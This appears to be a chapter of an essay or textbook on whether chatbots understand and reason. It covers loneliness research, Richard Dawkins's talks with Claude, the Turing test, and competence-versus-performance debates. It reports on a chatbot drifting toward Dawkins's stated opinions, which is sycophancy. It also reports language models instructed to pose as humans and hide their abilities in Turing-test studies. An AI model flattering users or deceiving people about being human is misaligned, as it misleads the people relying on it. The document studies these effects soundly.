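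The evidence for the rival explanation, that chatbot use makes people lonelier, is mixed. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly over a year to check whether changes in chatbot use came before changes in loneliness, or the reverse. Increases in social use of chatbots predicted increases in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analyses exploratory and urge caution. An event such as a bereavement could also drive both changes.

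Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of this had a significant effect on loneliness or the other outcomes, which included emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use the chatbot more did end up lonelier, according to Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review published by the maker of a wellbeing app. But because participants decided how much to use the chatbot, this finding is a correlation like those in the surveys.

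Experiments on loneliness suggest why people might keep crediting chatbots with understanding. Moen describes studies by De Freitas and colleagues in which about 15 minutes with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness roughly as much as talking to a person. Feeling heard explained more of this effect than the chatbot's performance did. The relief may not build up over time. In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) reports an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness over time, while daily chats with a highly supportive chatbot did not. If both results hold for someone like Daniel, feeling understood brings him some relief each evening and he wants it again the next day, so he has little reason to question the feeling.

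Need very probably adds to attribution, though nobody has measured by how much for chatbots. Everyone in Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot group used the same app, and they still disagreed about what it was like, so the differences came from the users. On average, people may still credit a system with more understanding when it understands more. To find out, a study would have to vary how much the system understood, and nobody has done that.

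### Richard Dawkins and Claudia

In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, Dawkins (2026) restates Turing's game as the rule that the longer, more rigorous and more searching the questioning, the more strongly we should believe that a machine that passes is conscious.

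He began with Turing's example, a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. Claude wrote one in a couple of seconds, then wrote versions in Gaelic and in the styles of Keats, Kipling and others. He then gave it a novel he was writing, and its comments seemed to him so subtle and intelligent that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He named this Claude "Claudia". When he asked about its sense of time, it replied that it apprehends time as a map apprehends space, and he wondered whether a being capable of that thought could be unconscious. After nearly two days he felt he had gained a friend, and he avoided mentioning his doubts to Claudia for fear of hurting its feelings.

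Dawkins's conclusion was about consciousness, which is a separate question, but most of his evidence bears on understanding. The best of it is Claude's comments on his novel. Because the book was unfinished, Claude could hardly have taken them from reviews, and good comments would be hard to explain unless the system had in some sense followed the story. But Dawkins quotes none of them, so readers can't check whether they were specific to his plot or would have flattered any novelist. He also doesn't mention any test that would have distinguished the two, such as asking about a scene that wasn't in the book.

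The length of the conversation helps Dawkins less than his rule implies, because by the second day Claudia's replies were continuing a text full of his own ideas. He suggested that a new Claude is born with every conversation and dies when the user deletes it. Claudia later wrote that Claudes "die by the thousands every day", which sounds like an independent and rather moving thought to anyone who hasn't read his earlier suggestion.

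Dawkins knew that chatbots tend to flatter, and he tried to check for it. In a footnote to *When Claudia met Claudius* (2026), he describes asking one new Claude whether Donald Trump was the worst president in American history and another whether he was the best. Both gave similar, noncommittal answers. The design was sensible, because only the opinion implied by the question differed. But he ran the test in new conversations, and he had formed his view of Claude in long ones. He had told Claudia, one of the long-running Claudes, that the company's limits on giving opinions were like those on a cabinet minister who has to toe the party line. When he described the experiment to Claudia, it said it was embarrassed by the other Claudes, and in a letter to a second long-running Claude, "Claudius", it dismissed its own earlier caution as "the Cabinet minister's hedge". Claudia may have been right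 about presidents, but it had moved in the direction Dawkins suggested and used his comparison to explain its earlier caution.

Dawkins's footnotes also record failures. Both chatbots kept wishing him good night in the morning, although they had information that he lived in Oxford. Claudius had him run a series of tests on a broken hearing aid, none of which worked, and a specialist then fixed it at once. The hearing aid episode is weak evidence against understanding, since a thoughtful friend could have made the same mistake. The greetings are slightly stronger evidence, because even a chatbot with no access to a clock would have stopped guessing if it understood that it didn't know the time. Dawkins reports these failures frankly and with some amusement, and doesn't treat them as evidence against his view.

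Defector's *The Claude Delusion* objects that nearly two days of chat is not "prolonged" by any serious standard. More days of the same questioning would not have helped much, for the same reason that ten riddles in a bad format would not have helped Ruth. His questioning fell short mainly on the other two adjectives, because he rarely asked anything that would have exposed a plausible reply given without understanding.

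In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick says that Dawkins knows he was uploading a file to servers that process text and return more of it, but prefers not to examine how they work. He adds that the feelings that seem to interest Dawkins most are his own. Gleick is largely right on the second point. Dawkins's embarrassment at the thought of confessing something to Claudia is a fact about Dawkins, and people have felt much the same about ELIZA. But this criticism does not apply to the sonnets, which ELIZA could not have written.

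Gleick says Dawkins has fallen for the ELIZA effect, which Freire and colleagues define as reading more understanding or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. By that definition, nobody can know that Dawkins has fallen for it without knowing how much understanding Claude's mechanisms justify, which is the point in dispute. The history of ELIZA shows that people who credit a chatbot with understanding can be wrong, but showing that Dawkins is wrong takes evidence about Claude.

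In *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, the mathematician Olle Häggström partly defends Dawkins using Turing's reply to the objection that only the machine itself could know whether it thinks. Turing answered that the same is true of other people, and that instead of arguing about it we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Häggström reads Dawkins as extending this courtesy to Claude. The usual objection is that other people's brains resemble ours and Claude's hardware does not. Häggström replies that nobody knows which resemblances matter, since each of us has only one confirmed example of a conscious being to generalise from. He grants one of the critics' main points, that Dawkins conflates intelligence and consciousness, and accepts that people's relationships with chatbots may turn out to be "just fake".

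This defence works against anyone who is certain that a machine can't have a mind, but it does little to support the attribution. If the convention covered everything that converses, it would cover DOCTOR, and Häggström's own list of doubtful cases ranges from dogs to coffee cups. We need a basis for deciding which things get the courtesy, and for a chatbot that can only be evidence about how it behaves or how it works.

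### What Turkle adds

Gleick was reviewing *Artificial Intimacy*, a 2026 book by Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT who has studied people's relationships with computers since the late 1970s. In an interview with Kane, DelViscio and colleagues, in *Are AI chatbots making us less human?*, she recalls starting with early personal computers, then studying video games and talking toys. According to the programme's host, Rachel Feltman, Turkle holds that even the simplest digital pets led people to care for them and to feel cared for in return. Those pets were keyring toys that did little more than prompt their owners to feed them, so her examples support the idea that people can feel cared for by something that plainly doesn't care.

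Turkle's newer point is that chatbots help create the illusion that they are people. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Cooperman (2026) admits to having named every car she ever drove, and asks whether chatbots are any different. Turkle answers that a car's owner projects a person onto it without any help from the car, whereas a chatbot says "I". She calls it a deception for any program to do this, and "the original sin of artificial intimacy".

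If Turkle is right, the user's need for company is only half of the explanation, and the other half is how the developer designed the program. Even a person with no special need for company may feel understood if the program talks about itself as a person would. Dawkins may be an example. Claudia described their conversation as "genuinely engaging", but a language model can easily produce such a sentence whether or not it reflects any real engagement.

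Her examples do not justify calling it deception. A program that did understand would presumably also say "I", and the word would not then mislead anyone about its understanding. The word is therefore very weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anyone judging a chatbot should ignore its first-person manner and its declarations of interest, and use the remaining evidence.

### Attribution as a starting point

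People's judgement that chatbots understand may still be worth a good deal. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that everyday attributions to chatbots are a reasonable place to start, though further evidence or argument could overturn them. They reason that we have no direct access to any mind but our own, that we credit other people with beliefs because that best explains what they say and do, and that, all else being equal, we should apply the same standard to machines. Their argument doesn't depend on how many people make these attributions, and they accept that everyone who sees a mind in a language model could be mistaken.

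In 1992, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a thought experiment about a lifelong pen-pal you have never met. You would not need to see this person to conclude that they had a mind. If a machine could do what the pen-pal did, Harnad says, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind "just because it was a machine".

The argument depends less on how long the correspondence lasts than on what it would include. Over a lifetime you would write about a new job and a quarrel with your brother, tell jokes that depended on letters from years before, and change your mind about things. A pen-pal who did not follow you could go wrong in any reply. Daniel's five months offer some of this, but mostly on one subject. Harnad's machine also has to do *everything* the pen-pal could do, so a system that managed only the sympathetic letters would not qualify.

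Grzankowski and colleagues limit their conclusion to mental states that don't require much of whatever has them. They think knowledge, beliefs and desires can be understood in this undemanding way, as when we say that a dog wants to go out without supposing that its wanting is exactly like ours. They advise more caution about conscious experience, which is demanding. By this standard, Dawkins started with the wrong attribution. He could reasonably have begun by saying that Claude knew what happened in his novel, but he went straight to consciousness. Their conclusion covers Daniel's claim that "it follows what I mean" if he meant that the chatbot knew which operation he was talking about, but not if he meant that it felt for him.

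Grzankowski and colleagues say we should credit a coherent conversational partner with a mind unless we have special reason to think appearances misleading. A critic can answer that the psychology of attribution seems to give us such a reason, because it suggests that people judge unreliably which things have minds. This objection has force against some of the appearances Grzankowski and colleagues list, such as "an interest in conversing when prompted", which developers can train into a chatbot to keep users talking. Coherence and knowledge of many topics are harder to dismiss, because a reader who doesn't need company can check them in a transcript. The case for crediting a chatbot with a mind is therefore strongest when it rests on evidence of this kind and not on how the conversation felt.

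Two kinds of evidence can defeat the judgement that a chatbot understands. Rebutting evidence gives a reason to think the judgement false. Weizenbaum's account of how ELIZA built its replies is evidence of this kind. For language models, critics rely on two arguments. The robustness argument holds that if a model's successes don't carry over to similar tasks, they were never due to the ability in question. The origin argument holds that training on text explains the model's behaviour without a mind. Undercutting evidence only removes the reason for believing the judgement. If a witness who identified a suspect turns out not to have been wearing her glasses, her testimony is no longer good evidence of guilt, but it doesn't follow that the suspect is innocent.

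Evidence that someone badly needs company is undercutting, meaning that it weakens the support their opinion gives to the claim that a chatbot understands them. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that people with no special need for company would say "it understands me" of 80% of the chatbots that understood them and 40% of those that did not. Their opinion would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise a 50% chance of understanding to about 67%. If people who badly need someone to talk to would say it of 95% and 80% respectively, the ratio would fall to about 1.2, and the same opinion would raise a 50% chance to only 54%.

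Someone who has heard Daniel's opinion should lower their estimate from 67% to 54% on learning how much he needed to be understood. They should not go below the 50% they started with, because his need is equally likely whichever kind of chatbot he has. Even if he would have praised any chatbot, the ratio would be 1 and they would be back at 50%. Harnad's pen-pal example illustrates the same point. Many people write letters because they are lonely, and loneliness may well lead them to overrate how well their correspondents understand them, but the correspondents still have minds.

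Critics who explain Daniel's opinion by his need have therefore given a good reason to discount it, but they haven't shown that the chatbot failed to understand him. Evidence for that would have to come from the replies or the system that produced them. Daniel could test how much his opinion is worth. A friend could take some of his old exchanges, replace half of the chatbot's replies with ones it had written to another user with a sick father, and ask Daniel to mark the replies that showed it had understood him. If he marked as many substitutes as originals, his opinion would be worth nothing as evidence, though the chatbot might still have understood him.

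## Questioning a machine under controlled conditions: Turing's imitation game

If Daniel marked his old exchanges, he would be trying to catch the chatbot out, which he hasn't done in five months. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes this kind of "aggressive probing" from "friendly conversation", using terms from the philosopher D. C. Dennett. People who chat with a system may accept it as intelligent without setting out to judge it, while a prober has decided in advance what would count against it.

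Turing's imitation game gives the questioner that job and adds two controls. A person answers questions alongside the machine, and the questioner has to say which is which. The person's answers give some idea of how a reasoner would have done, which Ruth's evidence lacked. If she had put her riddle to a person at the same time, and he had also said "a sugar cube", she would have thought less of the riddle. The forced choice deals with a weakness in Daniel's evidence. He can credit any number of chatbots with understanding, but Turing's questioner can pick only one of the two as the person.

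### The rules and the reason for them

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game played by three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thinks she will probably do best by telling the truth. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. In the version that later became standard, a machine and a person each try to convince the judge that they are the human.

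Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He thought that defining "machine" and "think" by their ordinary use would mean settling the matter with an opinion poll, which he called absurd. People can play the game and count the results. The game also keeps the machine's looks and voice out of the judgement, but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything.

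Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which Dawkins later also made to Claude. Turing's witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. It then spends half a minute adding 34957 to 70764 and gets 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

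Turing recognised that the imitation game can seem unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but he answered that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. On this view, a pass counts in the machine's favour, but a failure doesn't settle whether it can think.

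If passing the imitation game makes it more likely that a machine thinks, failing must make it less likely, but the drop can be tiny. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 5% of thinking machines could pass for human, because most of them think in ways that reveal they are machines, and that 0.1% of unthinking machines could. A thinking machine would then be 50 times as likely to pass as an unthinking one, so a pass would raise an even chance of thinking to 98%. It would be 0.95 times as likely to fail, so a failure would lower an even chance only to about 49%. The strength of a pass as evidence depends heavily on the 0.1% figure, and nobody could know much about that figure until machines started passing.

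### Machines that passed

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 the organisers of one event used this figure to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that Turing's figure was a forecast, not a pass mark. They add that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving.

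The evidence is much better for two language models that Jones and Bergen (2025) tested in the three-person game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge exchanged messages on a split screen with two witnesses, a person and a machine, for up to five minutes and then had to pick the human. Each participant judged four games and was a witness in four others, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

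GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two different prompts, which are written instructions given to a model before a conversation begins. The short prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o, with only the short prompt, and ELIZA were included as weaker opponents for comparison.

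The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human. If they had been guessing, every figure would be close to 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
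| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, so they weren't just guessing. But when they compared GPT-4.5 with a persona to a real person, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human almost three times out of four.

That result is odd, because a perfect copy of a person should win only half the time. Writing about an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argued in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine can beat people at this only if the experiment is flawed. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each witness with their own idea of what a human is like, and some humans don't fit it very well. This seems right, and it means the judges' idea was partly mistaken. Turing had expected something of the kind. Rapaport quotes his 1948 remark that whether we regard something as intelligent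 depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

The short five-minute limit could have made the machines harder to detect. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, therefore added 396 games lasting a full 15 minutes, with 205 people from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games on Prolific, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, though a drop of that size could also be due to chance.

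### What the judges asked

A pass in the five-minute games was not good evidence of reasoning, because the judges mostly didn't test for it. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo (27%), or how the conversation flowed (23%), though some said they just had a feeling.

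Turing had imagined something closer to an oral exam, which he described as a way to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner tries "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness points out that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question depends on the last answer, so a candidate can't prepare for them all. The typical conversation in the five-minute games had about eight messages, so the judge would have seen only about four replies from each witness, which leaves little room for such follow-up questions.

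Judging by the win rates, the game probably didn't measure reasoning. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, though GPT-4o can answer exam questions and ELIZA only rearranges what people type. Jones and Bergen accept that the game may measure how humanlike a machine is more than how intelligent it is. They insist, though, that a machine can't pass with simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than about half of the real people it is compared with. A witness whose replies made no sense would fail whatever its style. But if both witnesses can hold a sensible conversation about their weekend, which takes very little reasoning, the judge may have only style to choose by.

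Neither how often the judges used chatbots nor how much they said they knew about language models predicted their accuracy. Daniel's five months of using chatbots would probably not have made him a better judge than someone who had just started.

### Failing because of the instructions

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when its prompt gave it a persona and 36% when it didn't. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so whatever ability to reason it had was present in both. A judge who caught it playing without the persona and concluded that it couldn't think would have been judging the model by a fault in its instructions.

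Working out how to seem human is arguably itself a reasoning problem, and one that GPT-4.5 failed to solve even though the short prompt stated the goal. Bergen makes a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggesting that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that would take. This is a fair reading of the result, but it concerns one specialised skill, and later models may have it.

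In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to a language model and asked it to write the persona prompt. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences unfinished and isn't trying to seem intelligent or helpful. ChatGPT 5.2 then played this character in Finnish against real Finns. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would do better than chance, partly because everyday Finnish differs considerably from the formal written language. In 23 exchanges a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only 2 of those judgements were correct. The study is small, and the model had the advantage of receiving the length of the human's answer from the software. Still,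 the model could evidently describe how to seem human when prompted to do so.

### Too easy and too hard

Critics have long complained that the game is too easy because people are poor judges of intelligence. (Ned Block and John Searle went further and argued that even a flawless performance would not prove understanding.) The 23% of judges who picked ELIZA over a person seem to support the critics. But Jones and Bergen found that many judges had chosen ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." This makes the judges look less gullible, but it doesn't make the game a better test of intelligence, since ELIZA benefited from being so much worse than a modern chatbot.

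Better conditions might produce better judgements. Rahimov and colleagues ran a simple version of the test, in which people chatted with one partner for two minutes, and an enhanced version, in which they compared a person and a machine side by side for five. The enhanced version also had a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for a correct answer. When the machine was a small language model with a persona prompt, accuracy was 44% in the simple version and 71% in the enhanced one. Without the prompt, it was 68% and 93%. The differences are large, but each version had only 29 to 41 judges, and several things changed at once. Everyone in the simple version was talking to a machine, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 100%.

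Temtsin and colleagues returned to Turing's own rules. They set no time limit, and they also ran the game between a man and a woman to see how often judges get that version wrong. The judges were right in 16 of those 37 games, about what guessing would produce. They identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. The model clearly failed by Turing's standard, and the researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other models have passed.

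The evidence for that explanation is thin. The length of a game didn't predict whether the judge got it right, and two models passed in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model, and its prompt asked for "formal language" and no more than two sentences at a time, which is nearly the opposite of the style of a slangy teenager or an unfinished text message. It may have failed for the same reason GPT-4.5 did without its persona.

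The opposite complaint is that the game is too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest. For a modern language model, much of the deception is pretending not to know things. In the five-minute games, judges were especially accurate when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. One explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". A system that can solve research-level mathematics problems would have to hide this ability from the judge, because it could lose the game by reasoning well and answering correctly.

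Turing's reply about unhuman thinking applies here too, because it cautions against making much of a failure. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), the game offers only a sufficient condition for intelligence, since machines can fail it for reasons unrelated to intelligence. This answers the complaint that the game is too hard but makes the complaint that it is too easy more serious. If a failure shows almost nothing, the game is useful only when a machine passes, and so far machines have passed mostly by making small talk. The remedy would be to keep the human rival and the searching questions but change what the judge looks for. A judge testing for reasoning should score how well each witness handles follow-up questions, and shouldn't penalize either for answers that are too good.

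### An exercise: waiting in silence

In *A new twist on the Turing test?* (June 2026), Mano Singham proposed staying silent as a different way to spot a machine. Singham, a former college teacher, had noticed that students find silence after a question unbearable and soon start to answer. He had also read a journalist's account of interviewing people by keeping quiet until they filled the gap. When the journalist tried this on Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, Tilly just waited. Singham's own chatbot similarly carries on after a break of several weeks as though he had never left. He accepts that the test isn't conclusive, because some people are comfortable with silence, and one reader replied that they might fail it themselves.

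If a chatbot waits in silence for as long as its user does, how much does that show about whether it can reason?

A chatbot's silence during a pause shows almost nothing about its thinking, because the software runs the language model only when a message arrives. A programmer could add a timer that tells the model to say something after ten seconds of quiet, and the chatbot would start filling pauses without any change to its weights. ELIZA could pass a test of silence with the same timer. A person could also fail the test, since the software that Temtsin and colleagues used made each player wait for a reply before sending another message. A judge who stayed silent would have received nothing from the human witness either.

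A chatbot that receives no messages for three weeks isn't thinking during that time, since nothing is running. Someone might conclude that it can't think at all, but the silence doesn't show whether it thinks when it processes the next message.

Ruth could ask about her riddle, too, whether the result would have been different if the developer had changed the product but not the model, for example by giving the model room to write.

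## Why a system that can reason may fail a reasoning test

Suppose the chatbot had solved ten riddles for Ruth before it failed the one about the coffee bean. She could argue that a system able to reason would have solved that one too, so something else, perhaps memory, must explain the ten correct answers. This robustness argument is stronger than pointing to one silly answer, because it also gives a reason to discount the chatbot's successes.

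Grzankowski and colleagues introduce the argument with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor starts to suspect cheating, or that the student memorised answers to questions the tutor kept reusing. Applied to a language model, the argument has three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed reliably on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
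2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The weak point is the move to the third step, which holds only if a lack of ability explains the failure better than anything else does. The student may instead have been ill, or the other instructors may have written their questions in French.

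An ability should show itself under suitable conditions, but not necessarily under others. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that if we want to explain why Saul is so good at making friends, it is beside the point to test whether he can befriend jellyfish or make friends while he is asleep. Most disputes about failed tests are about whether the conditions were suitable.

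### Competence and performance

Linguists usually describe such cases using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying knowledge a person has, and performance, what the person does with it on a particular occasion. Most English speakers know the grammar needed to understand "The cat the dog the boy fed bit ran away," but they get lost because they run out of working memory. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the boy fed the dog, the dog bit the cat and the cat ran away.

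Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, using an example from research on infants. Babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know something about gravity. They still drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, and Firestone concludes that this is because they can't yet control their hands well. Other failures reflect missing knowledge, as when someone who speaks only English can't follow a conversation in Mandarin.

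Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in an experiment. This definition of competence doesn't assume that a machine knows anything. They complain that researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed at a task without the relevant competence, but seldom consider that it might fail despite having it.

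### Obstacles in the test

A test can be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, but turning the sums into stories also makes it a test of reading. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of such extra demands on 13 models. In one comparison, a model had to find the pattern in a grid of digits and complete it, either by writing the answer or by assigning the right answer a higher probability than the other options. In another, it had to tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. Hu and Frank either asked the model which sentence was better or checked which one it assigned a higher probability.

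The models generally did better when the test demanded less. In three of Hu and Frank's four kinds of task, this advantage was significantly smaller for larger models, much as older children cope better than younger ones with a badly worded question. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed earlier on the less demanding versions. A researcher who used only the demanding versions would have concluded that the abilities appeared later than they did.

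Hu and Frank stress that reducing a test's extra demands makes it purer, but not necessarily easier. For example, suppose a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people first think of $3. On problems like this, the larger models they tested strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer, even when they had only two answers to choose from.

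Counting letters is hard for a different reason. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. A person reading the word sees ten letters, but a model may receive three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters inside them. It is much like someone listening to an audiobook and having to say how many r's were in the last word. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a limit of perception, and think it doesn't support any strong conclusion about a model's cognitive abilities.

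Ruth could easily check this explanation by typing the word with a space between the letters, so that the model receives them more or less one at a time. If it then counts three r's, the tokens were the obstacle. If it still fails, the trouble may be with counting, which models also do unreliably without a tool or careful prompting, according to Millière and Rathkopf. The tokens don't completely excuse the failure, because a model with room to write could spell the word out before answering, as the audiobook listener probably would. If it answers "two" without doing so, that is some evidence that it doesn't recognise its own limits.

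Unreliable counting may also explain a failure that looks much more like a failure of reasoning. In 2023 Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. If Webb and colleagues are right, a model that can count with a small program should solve the scrambled puzzles too.

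### Obstacles in the system

Whatever a test's wording or format, a model can fail because it can do only a limited amount of computation when it must answer at once. Geiping and colleagues isolated this limit in an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Their model uses recurrent depth, which let them choose how many passes it made through its layers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few passes the model favoured "jars", and after more passes it favoured "glow sticks". The weights and the question stayed the same, and the model wrote nothing in between. A tester who had stopped it early would have recorded a failure of common sense. The 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is partly about whether limits of this general kind explain the models' failures.

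One process inside a model can also interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network developed a general method for these sums while it still held memorised answers from its training. Until further training removed those answers, they interfered with its results on new sums, and the network got some wrong even though it contained a correct method.

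A tester could hardly have discovered this from the wrong answers alone, and Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model. But with an obstacle like this, it is less useful to say that a system "can" reason. Users can give a chatbot more room to write, but they could not have removed the half-trained network's memorised answers. The network had the competence by Millière and Rathkopf's definition, but it was still of little use to someone who needed the sums done.

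### Comparing people and machines fairly

The best-known example of an unfair comparison comes from tests of nested sentences. Lakretz and colleagues tested whether models could match verbs to subjects in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." The model has to link "holds" to "man" and "are" to "keys". The models were almost perfect without the words "near the cabinet" but fell below chance with them, according to Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026). People generally do better than the models on the longer sentences.

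Andrew Lampinen noticed that in experiments comparing people and language models on nested sentences, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He put either two or eight example sentences before each question. With two examples, the smaller of his two models did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost all the nested sentences. Lappin notes that two examples contain less information than the human participants' instructions.

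Lampinen used larger models than Lakretz and colleagues did, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the two studies to the examples. But both of his models improved significantly when he gave them eight examples instead of two, and a model's weights don't change when it reads examples. The extra examples must have either brought out an ability the models already had or taught them a rule on the spot from a handful of sentences. Either explanation would weaken the conclusion, drawn from the earlier failure, that such models cannot handle nested grammar.

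Researchers can also make a comparison fairer by giving people the same restrictions as the machine. Firestone describes images that look like meaningless patterns to us but that image-recognition programs confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The programs had to choose a label from a fixed list, so they couldn't answer "some grey bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict, so part of the programs' apparent strangeness came from the limited choice of labels.

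People also fail reasoning tests in predictable ways. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah's Ark. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone. For example, they might think a shy man who loves books is more likely to be a farmer who belongs to a poetry society than to be a farmer. This is impossible, because every farmer in the poetry society is a farmer. Psychologists conclude that people who make these mistakes used a shortcut that usually works, not that they can't reason.

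Grzankowski and colleagues think a similar shortcut may explain how models handle an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the user changed the story so that the mother died in the crash. This resembles answering "two" about Moses, since in both cases a familiar question triggers its usual answer, but some people took it as proof that models only regurgitate text. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less easily fooled by the altered riddle. The comparison shows only that something that reasons can make this type of error, not that the model reasons the rest of the time.

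### The case against making excuses

Critics reply that this generosity has gone too far. They make their case most fully in a dispute about grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three models and 80 people whether sentences were grammatical. The models did little better than chance, tended to say yes, and often changed their answers when asked again.

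Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question also tested whether a model knew what "grammatically correct" means. People had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each pair, the models were close to perfect. The exception was nested sentences like the one about the cat, the dog and the boy, on which people scored only 47.1%.

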